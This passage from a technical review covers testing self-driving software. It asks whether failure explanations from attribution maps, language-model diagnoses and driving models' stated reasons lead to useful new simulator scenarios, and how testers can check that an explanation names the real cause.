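- **The network doesn't treat the oncoming car as a reason to avoid it.** The new scenes make that car the main threat.

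After retraining, the network closes the throttle and brakes at about 40% of full strength throughout frames 120 to 132. That is a clear change from last-moment braking, although the paper doesn't show what the original network did in those frames. A second case allows a more direct comparison. When a vehicle turns across the car's path, the original network keeps the throttle almost fully open and barely brakes between frames 150 and 181. Over the same frames, the retrained network releases the throttle and builds up to 63% braking.

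Part of the diagnosis doesn't match the control log. It describes the original network as oscillating between directions, but the steering in the published frames stays within half a percent of straight ahead until the last one. The throttle and brake values show that the car reacted late, but not that wavering caused the delay. A tester who trusted the description might build scenes around a problem the network doesn't have.

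### Hiding the highlighted regions

If the attribution maps are wrong, SPHINX will build its scenes around the wrong part of the image. Do and colleagues therefore tested whether the highlighted regions influenced the steering. They took a sequence of 13 frames, covered the regions that the most important concepts highlighted, and ran the network again. The steering changed noticeably, especially in the early and middle frames. When they covered the same number of randomly placed patches instead, the steering stayed almost the same.

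This is good evidence that the maps were informative for that sequence. It also rules out the possibility that covering any part of the image would have changed the steering. But around the eighth frame, the network turned the wheel as far as it would go whether or not the regions were covered. Do and colleagues attribute the turn to the overall shape of the scene. If so, the highlighted regions were not necessary for the strongest steering command in the sequence.

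Thirteen frames from one manoeuvre are also too few to establish how often the maps are right across four networks and five situations. The test measured steering, but the failures in both case studies were mainly failures to brake. A map that correctly shows what influenced the steering may miss what should have triggered the brakes. Do and colleagues would need to repeat the test on the brake and throttle in many failed runs. Even that would check only the maps, and the written diagnosis could still be wrong when the map is correct.

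### Testing the loop without the explanation

Do and colleagues attribute SPHINX's lead to its explanations, but they don't compare it with a version without them. SPHINX differs from ChatScene and LLM-Attacker in many other ways, including how it designs and checks scenes. Along with the explanations, its vision-language model receives the camera frames and the control log. In the wrong-way case, the frames and log are enough to show that the car keeps its throttle open while another vehicle approaches head-on. Of the four problems in the diagnosis, only the one about attention requires looking inside the network.

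Two more experiments would show how much the maps contribute. In one, the vision-language model would get everything except the maps and the signal based on them, and in the other, it would get maps from an unrelated drive. If the success rates stayed near 90% in both, they would be due to the diagnosis from video, the scene design or the retraining. If they fell towards LLM-Attacker's 58% to 70%, the maps would account for much of the difference.

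The closest evidence is the *XMutant* driving test, because DeepJanus makes the same kind of alteration without a map. In that test, the maps mainly made the search faster. Chen and colleagues did not retrain the network, so their test can't show whether failures found with a map are also more useful for repairing the network.

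## Can a language model's diagnosis of a failure produce useful new tests?

A language model can write a diagnosis of a failure from the logs, the recorded signals, the scene description and, if the tester has it, the source code. Unlike attribution maps, this does not require access to the driving network's internal activity. The diagnosis leads to useful tests only if it names the right cause and a program can turn that cause into constraints on new scenes.

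### From a recording to a written cause

A few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of data, far more than a language model can read at once. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes how a system for Volvo's driverless mining trucks deals with this. An investigation usually starts from a short ticket, which may record only that a truck stopped unexpectedly, and the time given may be several minutes off. Conventional programs search the logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, and pick out unusual signals around them. A language model then condenses the results into an event chain, which is a timeline of messages, state changes and anomalies.

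Several copies of the model work separately from this event chain, each using a different method. One builds a fault tree, working backwards from the symptom through the conditions that could have caused it. Another traces logged messages back to the code that sent them. Each copy must look for evidence against its own hypotheses, and a hypothesis ranks higher if several copies reach it.

In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp that represented a forbidden drop, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The software searched for non-drivable terrain only below a certain speed, so when the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, the search switched off and the software missed the edge. The person who filed the ticket had noticed the overspeed and blamed the speed control. When a single copy of the model handled the whole case, all three of its hypotheses followed the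 ticket's theory. The Volvo system gives such theories to only one copy, and another copy, working without the theory, found the real cause. A tester who blamed the speed control might vary the slope and the load, but the useful test is a hazard that appears just as the truck crosses the speed threshold.

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), Riddell and colleagues analysed 48,000 simulated diagnoses of failures in cloud computing systems and found that a model rarely drops an early theory or a hint from its instructions, even when later evidence contradicts it.

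On 12 past incidents, the Volvo system's top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for the single copy. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single copy. Two engineers who knew the fixes judged the explanations. The first accepted at least one explanation in nine cases, the second in four. In three cases, the system identified a file or module that the fix had changed, but both engineers rejected every explanation, so a tester who trusted those explanations would have tested the relevant part of the software but varied the wrong conditions.

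The event chain was more dependable. Both engineers said it narrowed the search to at least the right area in eight cases, including two in which neither accepted a hypothesis. *AutonomyLens* (2026), which proposes a similar loop in simulation, recommends that the model cite the time windows and signals behind each suggestion so that a tester can check them.

### Repeating an outcome or preserving a mechanism

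The Volvo researchers left the task of building scenarios from the hypotheses to future work. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bug2Scenario*. Their system starts from one failure in simulation and produces variants that should fail for the same reason. Engineers can rerun these variants after every software update.

A variant of a failed test can have the same outcome for a different reason. Suppose a car hits a van parked partly across its lane because it brakes too late. In one variant, the road is wet and the van is a lorry, but the car again brakes too late. In another, a driver runs into the back of the car. An oracle records a collision in both. If engineers fix the late braking, the rear-end collision will still happen, and they may wrongly conclude that the repair didn't work.

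Cao and colleagues describe a collision with another road user in the car's path. A language model that received only a summary of the scene and the label "collision" wrote a variant in which the car ran a red light instead. When the model received a description of how the collision happened, it wrote a variant that kept the original conflict.

To get that description, the system first collects the scene, the oracle's result and the records from just before the failure. In the collision example, these records include the car's speed and braking, the objects nearby and the planned route. A language model explains the failure, and the system condenses the explanation into a "root-cause pattern" with four parts:

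- **Entities:** the road users, signals, puddles or stretches of road involved.
- **Interaction:** what happened between them, such as an obstacle blocking the route and the car failing to slow down.
- **Outcome:** the collision or other violation that followed.
- **Constraints:** what every variant has to keep, such as an obstacle near the route and a journey that passes it.

Any part of the explanation that the evidence doesn't support goes into a separate field for uncertainties and does not become a constraint. The model can then change the type of road user, the speed, the weather or the shape of the route, as long as the constraints hold.

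### Separating the proposal, the coordinates and the verdict

The language model proposes variants in general terms. It can easily suggest the same obstruction on a wet road, but if it also writes the simulator file, it may put the obstacle inside a building or leave out a required field. In *Bug2Scenario*, a conventional program instead fills in the positions, speeds and weather values, then checks that the scene is physically possible and that the car's route still passes the relevant location.

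The model shouldn't decide whether a variant succeeded either. It wrote the explanation, so it might interpret the new run to fit. Instead, people make the final judgement, using evidence from runs of the Autoware driving software in CARLA. Keeping these steps separate also helps with debugging, because if one response contained the idea, the coordinates and the verdict, a tester could not easily tell whether a variant had failed because the diagnosis was wrong or because a car was badly placed.

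Even with these checks, many variants produced nothing useful. Of the 360 that Cao and colleagues generated with the root-cause pattern, 10 failed because the simulator could not place a road user, 10 hung, and 143 left only partial records with no detected failure. In another 19, the car reached its destination safely. Feeding simulator results back to the model can help it write scenes that run. *FaultGene* (2026), a test generator for driving software on its real hardware, produced more valid and runnable scenarios with such feedback than a language model did in one attempt.

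### Sixty-five variants against fifty-three

Cao and colleagues took their failures from DriveFuzz, a program that repeatedly alters scenarios and runs them. In 1,000 runs, 169 triggered at least one oracle. Of these, 150 involved a red-light violation, 76 a lane invasion, 23 a collision and 10 a car that got stuck, with some runs counted under more than one label. A manual check found 13 runs whose labels differed from DriveFuzz's records and another 19 that were uncertain, so some of the starting points were unreliable.

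Cao and colleagues selected 30 failures, giving extra weight to the rarer kinds, and had six language models each write two variants of every failure using the root-cause pattern. For comparison, each model also wrote one variant of every failure from only the scene summary and the failure label. They compared these 180 variants with the first of each pair written with the root-cause pattern. Both methods used the same program for the coordinates and the same simulator.

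| Result, out of 180 variants | With root-cause pattern | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle detected any failure | 94 | 87 |
| Failure looked compatible with the original | 84 | 72 |
| Reviewers confirmed the same mechanism | 65 | 53 |
| Same mechanism, confirmed or partial | 99 | 80 |

Values in the last row can exceed those in the first because a variant may keep the dangerous interaction but end in a near miss. These near misses don't reproduce the failure, but they show testers where it begins and ends.

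If the pattern made no difference, a gap at least as large as 65 to 53 would arise by chance about one time in ten (*p* = 0.104). For 99 to 80, the chance is about one in a hundred (*p* = 0.011). Both calculations treat the 180 pairs as independent, although they come from only 30 failures. If a failure is easy to vary with the pattern, the pattern will probably help several of the six models at once, so the evidence is probably weaker than these values suggest. The effect also differed by model, from one fewer confirmed variant out of 30 with Gemini 2.5 Pro to five more with GPT-5.1.

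The type of failure made a large difference:

| Original failure involved | Confirmed with pattern | Confirmed without |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Red-light violation | 39.8% | 29.6% |
| Lane invasion | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Stuck car | 38.9% | 25.0% |

For collisions, guidance lowered the rate of clear reproductions by 4.2 points, from 11 of 72 variants to 8. A difference this small could easily be chance, and guidance did better when partial cases were counted. The more serious problem is that 64 of the 72 guided variants did not clearly reproduce the failure. A collision requires two road users to reach the same place at the same moment, so a small change of speed or position can prevent it, whereas a red-light violation needs only a signal on the route and software that ignores it.

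The comparison also doesn't show which part of the guidance helped. The models without the root-cause pattern also lacked the records from just before the failure and the list of constraints. They might have done as well with the raw records alone, in which case the benefit would come from the records rather than the diagnosis.

### Nine failures that resisted

Nine of the 30 failures had no confirmed variant after the first round. Cao and colleagues continued with these, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the earlier variants, the results of running them, and the reviewers' verdicts. They removed a failure from the experiment as soon as it had one confirmed variant.

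| Round | Failures remaining at the start | New variants | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 42 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

Three successes in 132 attempts is a rate of 2.3%. At that rate, there would have been a 29% chance that none of the 54 first-round variants of these failures succeeded. The recoveries may therefore have come from making more attempts. To measure what the feedback contributed, Cao and colleagues would have needed a second group of new variants written without it.

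More history did not help in the later rounds. By round 5, the model received 20 earlier records along with the original failure, up from six in round 2. The original records may be part of the problem. All nine failures had two or three labels, and for at least three of the six that remained, the labels conflicted with the record of the run. One was labeled as a collision, lane invasion and stuck, but its record confirmed only the collision. If the lane invasion never happened, no variant can preserve it. Engineers could rerun the original scenario several times to see which outcomes recur, then correct the labels before asking for more variants.

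Cao and colleagues also suggest finding out why each variant failed before trying again. The program that sets coordinates needs correcting if the obstacle was in an impossible position, and the constraints need correcting if the scene ran properly but the conflict disappeared. Adding both cases to a longer prompt leaves the model to work out the difference.

Manual review limits how far this approach can scale. Two doctoral students used videos and traces to judge the 360 variants in the main comparison. If each variant took ten minutes, that was 60 hours of work. At the same rate, reviewing twelve variants of each of the 169 original failures would take 338 hours, and a software update could require a new review of any variant that still fails. Stopping early avoided eight of 36 calls to the language model, but this saving is small compared with the reviewers' time.

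Automatic screening could reduce human review but not replace it. Of the 84 guided variants that looked compatible with the original failure, at least 19 did not meet the reviewers' strict standard. The reviewers' judgements are also somewhat uncertain. Cao and colleagues do not report how often the two students agreed, and the two Volvo engineers disagreed in 5 of 12 cases about whether any explanation was acceptable.

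### Choosing training scenes from failure logs

Xia, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Failures to Fixes*, use a diagnosis to repair the driving model. Their system, SERA, runs the model in CARLA and gives the log to a small language model, LLaMA-3 8B, which extracts failure patterns such as late braking near junctions. SERA then searches a bank of 1,000 driving clips rather than creating scenes. Each clip has a text description of the weather, time, place and events.

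The score of a clip *s* is its average similarity to the *n* failure patterns:

*r*(*s*) = (1/*n*) Σ similarity(*s*, *p*ᵢ)

Averaging a clip's similarities to different failure patterns can favour the wrong clips. Suppose there are two patterns, and one clip has similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another has 0.55 and 0.55. The second clip has the higher average, although the first is a much better example of one of the failures. SERA can correct this in a further step called reflection, in which the language model reviews the selected clips, looks for failures they don't cover, and replaces redundant clips. Training on the final selection lasts two passes.

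Xia and colleagues tested four driving models on 220 short routes. The driving score rewards progress along the route and subtracts for violations.

| Driving model | Before | Random clips | Clips matched to failures | Matched clips plus reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 7.83 | 7.10 | 7.50 | 8.28 |
| UniAD | 33.64 | 32.20 | 33.25 | 35.10 |
| VAD | 34.21 | 32.85 | 33.90 | 35.64 |
| TCP | 31.78 | 29.90 | 30.90 | 33.03 |

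Matching clips to the diagnosed failures worked better than choosing them at random, but it still left all four models worse than before the extra training. Only the reflection step produced an improvement. That step uses the failure patterns, but it also makes the selection more varied, and variety alone might explain part of the gain. Having the language model diversify a random selection without seeing the failures would help test this.

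The improvements are small. UniAD's success rate rose from 8.12% to 9.58%, or about three more routes out of 220. Xia and colleagues don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, or whether the final score came from different routes than the diagnosis. If the routes were the same, SERA was tested only on failures it had already seen, so the results don't show how well its repairs carry over to new roads.

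SERA's logs also limit what its diagnosis can contain. A typical entry gives the coordinates where the car ran a red light or left its route, but not what the car had detected. Late recognition and hesitant steering would produce nearly the same entry, so SERA would retrieve the same clips for both.

### How much the diagnosis adds

Finding collisions does not require a diagnosis. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a language model traffic rules, driving-test questions and a list of common pre-crash situations, but no information about how the tested cars had failed. A second program adjusted the surrounding traffic to block the car's view and its escape routes. The resulting scenes caused collisions in 82.0% of runs, compared with 75.1% for ChatScene. A high collision rate is therefore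 weak evidence that a diagnosis was right, or that one was made at all.

Advice based only on outcomes may not help either. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) had one language model write highway scenes and a more capable one advise it whenever the search stalled. They told the adviser how often and how soon recent scenes had led to collisions, but not why the car had failed to avoid them. At the car's normal speed, 90.8% of scenes written with advice ended in a collision, compared with 92.6% of those written without it. At a lower speed, the figures were 90.3% and 91.8%. The comparison is somewhat biased against advice, because advice was given when the search was going badly, and Ghazal and colleagues make no causal claim from it.

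The most direct test of a diagnosis comes from *CurricuVLM* (2025), a training method for simulated cars. GPT-4o describes each dangerous event from a few images, then looks for a recurring weakness across a batch of events (20 in the best-performing version). Another program picks paths for nearby vehicles to expose this weakness, and the car trains on the new scenes. In dangerous test scenes, the trained car crashed 25.1% of the time, compared with 32.6% when the researchers removed the diagnosis and aimed the nearby vehicles at likely collision points instead.

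This 7.5-point difference is the clearest sign that a diagnosis can help, but the test scenes came from the method's own generator. A competing method that simply trained more on scenes with a high predicted risk of collision did almost as well on the same scenes, at 26.2%. On ordinary recorded traffic, the competing method had a slightly lower crash rate than *CurricuVLM*, 15.1% versus 16.0%.

The generator also uses very little of what GPT-4o writes. A diagnosis may describe slow reactions to merging traffic and recommend earlier changes of speed, but the program that picks the paths uses only whether the threat is in front, behind, left or right. In another experiment, the researchers switched off the car's lidar in one direction at a time, and the generator placed most of the threatening vehicles in the blind area. This is a good check because the researchers knew where the car was blind,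 but counting which side of the car other vehicles hit would probably have identified the same area without a language model.

On this evidence, a diagnosis helps modestly when the aim is to keep new scenes close to a known weakness. In *Bug2Scenario*, adding evidence, diagnosis and constraints together produced 12 more confirmed variants out of 180, a gain that could be due to chance. None of these experiments gave a generator the same logs and images without the diagnosis, so it is still unknown whether the written reasons add anything to the evidence behind them.

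## How can testers tell whether an explanation names the real cause?

Suppose a simulated car drifts out of its lane on a bend, beside a row of parked cars. A language model attributes the drift to the parked cars, which is plausible because they narrow the road, but the real cause is a worn lane marking. The tester makes 200 copies of the scene with different parked cars. The worn marking stays in every copy, so the car keeps drifting and the diagnosis seems confirmed. Engineers then retrain the system on roads lined with parked cars, which doesn't fix the fault.

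Testers can catch an explanation that names the wrong cause with three checks. The weakest is to scramble the network's weights and see whether the explanation changes, which shows whether it depends on what the network learned. A stronger check is to hide the region the explanation names and see whether the network's output changes. The strongest is to add or remove the named condition in simulation and see whether the system fails more or less often.

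### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing an attribution method by replacing a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random numbers. If the method still draws much the same attribution map, the map can't help to debug the network. In their example, the function is *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. A gradient-based explanation of this function is the pair (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it has to change when the weights do.

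*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names two popular methods that failed, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose maps did not depend on the network's weights or the training data. Such maps can still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) notes that an edge detector also produces a visually coherent map, although that map has nothing to do with the network's decision.

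*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of the check depends on the images and the task. On images containing two objects, where only one determined the right answer, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that explanations from methods that leave the gradients unmodified do change when the weights are scrambled, and that the result depends on how the weights are randomised. Testers should therefore run the check on their own network instead of relying on the 2018 list. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the check to object detectors, which are closer to driving perception than image classifiers are.

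Passing this check proves little, since a map can change when the network's weights are scrambled and still highlight the wrong thing. The check is also nearly useless for a diagnosis that a separate language model writes from video and logs. Scrambling the weights would make the car drive differently, so the text would change whether or not the original diagnosis was right.

### Hiding the named region

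A masking test hides parts of an input in order of the importance the explanation assigns them and records how the output changes. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), a study of text retrieval, runs the test twice, once starting with the most important parts and once with the least important. If the explanation is faithful, the output changes early in the first run and late in the second. SPHINX used a simpler comparison with randomly placed patches.

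A stricter version treats the attribution scores as numerical predictions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure by Yeh and colleagues called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *x* is the input, *I* is what the tester removes from it, *s* is the network's output and φ holds the attribution scores. The first term is the predicted change and the second is the observed change. If the scores predict that removing a patch of glare will change the steering by 0.35, but it changes by 0.05, the squared error is 0.09.

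A grey square used to mask part of a road scene is itself a strange sight, so the network may react to the square. Image editing can reduce this problem. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three tools for erasing objects from camera images and chose the one that was best at also removing shadows and reflections. They still had to discard some scenes, such as those where the red glow of a tail light remained after the vehicle was erased. Even a perfect edit to recorded images shows only how the network's output changes, and that change may not be enough to prevent a crash.

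### Adding and removing the condition

In simulation, a tester can change a condition and let the whole drive play out. The following failure rates are invented:

| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Sun high | 2% | 3% |
| Sun low | 20% | 60% |

If the explanation names only the wet road and the tester checks it with the sun high, wetting the road raises the failure rate from 2% to 3%. Detecting this difference reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level) takes about 3,800 runs each on wet and dry roads, so the tester will probably dismiss the wet road as harmless. When the sun is low, a wet road triples the failure rate, and detecting the increase takes only a little over 20 runs on each surface.

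An explanation that names only low sun is closer to the truth but still leads to a bad repair. The tester compares failure rates on dry roads, finds 20% with low sun and 2% without it, and considers the cause confirmed. Engineers then retrain the system on dry roads with low sun until the failure rate there falls to 2%. If the worst failures come from sunlight reflecting off the wet surface, many of them will remain, and no test on a dry road will find them.

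Adding the separate effects does not predict the combined one. The wet road adds 1 point and low sun adds 18, which would give 21% for both. The actual rate is 39 points higher. With *W* = 1 for a wet road and *S* = 1 for low sun, the failure rate in per cent is

2 + 1*W* + 18*S* + 39*WS*

The last term is the interaction. Without it, a model fitted to an equal number of runs for each combination of road and sun conditions would predict a failure rate of about −8% on a dry road with the sun high, which is impossible. It would also predict 13% on a wet road with the sun high, where the true rate is 3%.

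Removing a condition, unlike adding it, shows how many of the observed failures needed it. Of 100 runs with both a wet road and low sun, 60 fail. Drying the road would reduce the failures to 20, and raising the sun would reduce them to 3. The two changes would prevent 40 and 57 failures respectively, which add up to more than 60 because most of the failures need both conditions. The tester therefore can't single out either condition as the cause and should keep the pair together as one corner case.

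*Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025) shows how a missing interaction can produce a wrong test verdict. The researchers checked whether CARLA's public leaderboard applied the right penalties to driving scores. The score also depends on how much of the route the car completes and how much of it the car drives outside its lane, and these two interact. Every estimated penalty matched the rules when the model included this interaction. When the researchers left it out, the estimated penalty factor for hitting another vehicle was, for one driving system, 0.48 instead of 0.60, so the test reported a fault in correct software.

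### Finding causes in test logs

Testers often have a large log of past runs and want to learn causes from it without rerunning everything. A confounder, something that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome, can mislead them. *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car's target speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. The type of road affects both.

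Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car drifts in 20% of runs on bends and 2% on straight roads, whatever its speed. If 80% of the slow runs and 20% of the fast runs are on bends, the log shows drifting in 16.4% of slow runs and 5.6% of fast ones. Driving slowly appears to cause drifting. To correct this, the tester calculates the failure rate at a given speed *v* for each road type *r* separately, and then weights the results by how common each type is overall:

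P(drift | do(speed = *v*)) = Σ P(drift | speed = *v*, road = *r*) × P(road = *r*)

The "do" means the tester sets the speed instead of observing it. If half of all runs are on bends, the answer is 11% at either speed, so speed has no effect.

Giamattei and colleagues built this reasoning into a test generator called CART. It learns a graph of causes and effects from an initial set of tests. It then takes promising tests, picks one input to change in each, and uses the graph to predict the result for every possible value of that input. CART runs only the most promising version in the simulator and adds the result to its data. Generating a test takes about 7 seconds, and running it takes about 9 minutes.

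They tested Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The tests varied 16 inputs, such as weather and road type, and checked six safety requirements. Each method ran for 20 two-hour sessions. The main competitor, SAMOTA, also predicts results to save simulator time, but it uses ordinary machine learning instead of a causal graph.

| Method | Initial tests | Average violations per session |
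|---|---|---|
| CART | 100 | 13.65 |
| CART | 39 | 10.95 |
| SAMOTA | 100 | 8.80 |
| SAMOTA | 39 | 9.45 |
| Random | none | 5.25 |

CART was clearly ahead with 100 initial tests, but with 39 its lead over SAMOTA could be chance. The two-hour sessions do not include the initial tests, and running 100 of them takes 15 hours at 9 minutes each. More than half of the violations in the best version were failures to reach the destination in time, and no method made the car hit a pedestrian. CART also combines the six requirements differently from SAMOTA, so the causal graph may not account for the whole lead.

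The experiment measured whether the graph led the search to violations, but not whether the graph's arrows were right. In one illustration, a two-wheeled vehicle was nearby in nine of ten runs where the car violated the requirement on distance from other vehicles. Giamattei and colleagues suggest that the obstacle detector may be poor at recognising two-wheelers. But the search selected runs that were predicted to fail, so two-wheelers may be common in them for another reason. Rerunning each scene with only the two-wheeler removed would test the suggestion directly.

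Logs can reveal stressors that testers would not think to put in a scene. Foster and colleagues compared driving systems in two simulated cars, a Lincoln and a small BMW Isetta. Both systems that had learned to drive from sensor data in the Lincoln committed worse infractions in the BMW. The estimated effect of switching cars barely changed when Foster and colleagues used only half the data, in which the two cars never drove the same route. Other researchers work backwards from a failure. *ACAV* analyses accident recordings to find the decisions that caused the crash, and Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, look for the causes of simulated violations.

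### Driving models that write out their reasons

Some recent driving models write a sentence such as "slow down for the red traffic light" before they output a planned path. This sentence is appealing as an explanation because it comes from the system under test. Its usefulness to testers depends on whether it is true of the scene, whether the car does what it describes, and whether it influences the path.

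Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, examined 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from Nvidia. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, 43 of them because the text did not match the scene. For instance, one text placed a vehicle in the car's own lane when it was in the next lane. They judged the text reliable in 16 of 42 lane changes, compared with 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle. They chose the scenes for variety, so these are not rates for ordinary driving.

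For 26 of the 100 reliable texts, the path didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. A mismatch is therefore a good reason to look at a scene more closely, even if the text doesn't reveal the cause.

Manalu and colleagues found a worse match for the same model. When the text gave a direction, left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes. Part of the difference may come from their measurement, which considered only the side where the path ended. A car that moves left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Yu and colleagues found that automatic checks worked better when they accounted for lanes. Bends alone are less likely to explain why the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only one centimetre.

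A close match between a model's text and its driving doesn't show that the text affects the driving either. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling*, another model, AutoVLA, went the way it had stated in 187 of 202 scenes. Yet rewriting its text to recommend something else moved the path less than deleting the text did. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the model ORION's text agreed with its driving more often than either tested Alpamayo model's text did. But inserting a text that had accompanied braking shortened ORION's planned path by an average of 0.437 metres, while shuffling the words of that text into nonsense shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres.

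The likely reason is a common cause, as in the example of speed and road type. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), some models derive both the text and the path from the same visual features, without making the path depend on the text. The image is then the common cause, and the two outputs agree without either influencing the other.

Alpamayo 1.5 does respond to what the text means. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted text about a car ahead while the model drove on an empty simulated road, and after 5.9 seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. They regard such effects as upper bounds because the simulated images were unlike the model's training data. On real images, Manalu and colleagues found that the most effective rewrite of the text moved the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, so the text has some influence,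 but the model relies far more on the camera images.

Changing the scene gives mixed results too. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the text had named, the new text never treated it as still present, but the path did not always follow the new text. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 described the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of cases and planned a suitable path in 15.4%, but it did both, with the response tied to the hazard, in only 4.6%. A model they had trained to keep its text and actions consistent scored 7.6% on this combined measure. The difference is about five scenes versus three, too few to show that the training helped. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, which may have lowered all the scores.

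*Lost in Fog* (2026) reports more encouraging results for an earlier Alpamayo model. When disturbed sensor images changed the model's stated reason, its path deviated 5.3 times as far as when the reason stayed the same. But a severe disturbance could change both the reason and the path, so the result supports using a changed reason as a warning sign, not as a way to identify the cause.

A correct account of the scene also doesn't guarantee good driving. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across the models, accuracy on these questions did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the planned paths.

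### Testing an explanation that may be wrong

A tester can reply that an explanation only has to suggest what to try, because running the simulator will show whether the suggestion was right. CART supports this view, since an unverified causal graph led to more violations than the alternatives.

The reply holds if the tester can vary the named condition on its own and also runs the scene without it. In the example at the start of this section, 200 tests failed to rule out the parked cars as the cause because none of them removed the cars. Tests without them would have shown the self-driving car drifting just as often. The tester must also check that the new runs fail through the same mechanism, which required manual review in *Bug2Scenario*.

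Testing wrong suggestions still takes time. Five suspected conditions, each present or absent, make 32 combinations. Running each combination 20 times takes 640 runs, or 96 hours at CART's 9 minutes per run. A better explanation saves much of that time by narrowing the list, although a tester who narrows it to one condition can miss an interaction between conditions.

Testers can't use simulation to check whether a condition caused a failure if the simulator can't produce that condition. Causal inference formalizes this limit as a requirement called positivity. As Foster and colleagues explain, every condition of interest must have a non-zero probability of appearing in the data. If no run contains sunlight reflecting off a wet road, no statistical method can estimate its effect.

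A simulator that represents the condition badly is more dangerous than one that leaves it out. Suppose its wet-road setting makes the surface darker and more slippery but doesn't show the sun's reflection. If the reflection causes all the extra failures, the tester will measure a 20% failure rate with low sun on both dry and wet roads, instead of 20% on dry roads and 60% on wet ones, and will reject a correct explanation. Before rejecting the explanation, the tester has to check that the wet-road images contain the glare named in it, because without that glare the explanation hasn't been tested.

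## Can the loop find cases that the simulator cannot represent?

A loop that starts from simulated failures cannot by itself find cases that the simulator cannot represent, because explanations of those failures can only include conditions that the simulator produced. It can still find new combinations of those conditions. For example, if a simulator has rain, low sun, lorries and cyclists, a search can reach a cyclist overtaking a lorry in the rain at sunset, even if nobody has ever specified that combination. But if the simulator has no mobility scooters, someone has to add them before the loop can find failures that involve them.

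Whether a corner case is an unexplored combination or a missing element can depend on the simulator. The truck carrying traffic lights is an unexplored combination if testers can attach any object to any vehicle, but it is a missing element if the simulator only allows traffic lights beside a road.

Testers can detect gaps in a simulator by trying to reproduce real failures in it. If no setting makes the system fail as it did on the road, the simulator probably lacks something that contributed to the failure. For example, SEDE could not find a rule for one group of misread photographs, possibly because its simulated faces wore no jewellery.

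### Crash reports

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA. Each report has a short narrative and fixed fields, such as the type of road and how each vehicle was moving. Parashar and Fan turned these reports into tests for a simple rule-based driver in the MetaDrive simulator. They grouped the reports into 20 clusters by their fields and narrative wording, and made one test per cluster so that common crashes would not crowd out rare ones. For each cluster, a language model rewrote a narrative to suit the simulator and converted it into speeds, gaps and a road layout. If the first run ended without a collision, the model adjusted the settings once to bring the vehicles closer together.

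Seventeen of the 20 scenes matched the fields they came from, and the adjustment narrowed the smallest gap in 14 of 16 cases. The other four scenes had ended in a collision straight away. They were the only scenes with a work zone, which the model had added by mistake in one of them. The simulated driver reacted less to traffic cones than to vehicles and often hit the cones. Work zones appear in 9 of the 235 reports that Parashar and Fan used, so 20 tests drawn in proportion to the reports would probably have included at most one work zone.

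MetaDrive already had cones, however, so the reports pointed to a neglected combination rather than a missing element. The method filters out missing elements. Of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable narrative, and Parashar and Fan kept only those in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because the simulator could easily reproduce these movements. That step removed 88% of the remaining reports. A team that wanted to extend its simulator could start with the discarded reports, list what the simulator would need to reproduce each crash, and build the most common items first.

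In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) started from 387 reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They left out rear-end collisions, leaving 180 reports, and merged similar cases into 33 starting scenarios. A language model extracted the details. It got the type of road user right 97.6% of the time but the position only 87.8%. The researchers corrected its errors by hand. All 33 scenarios ran in CARLA, and 31 matched the original reports.

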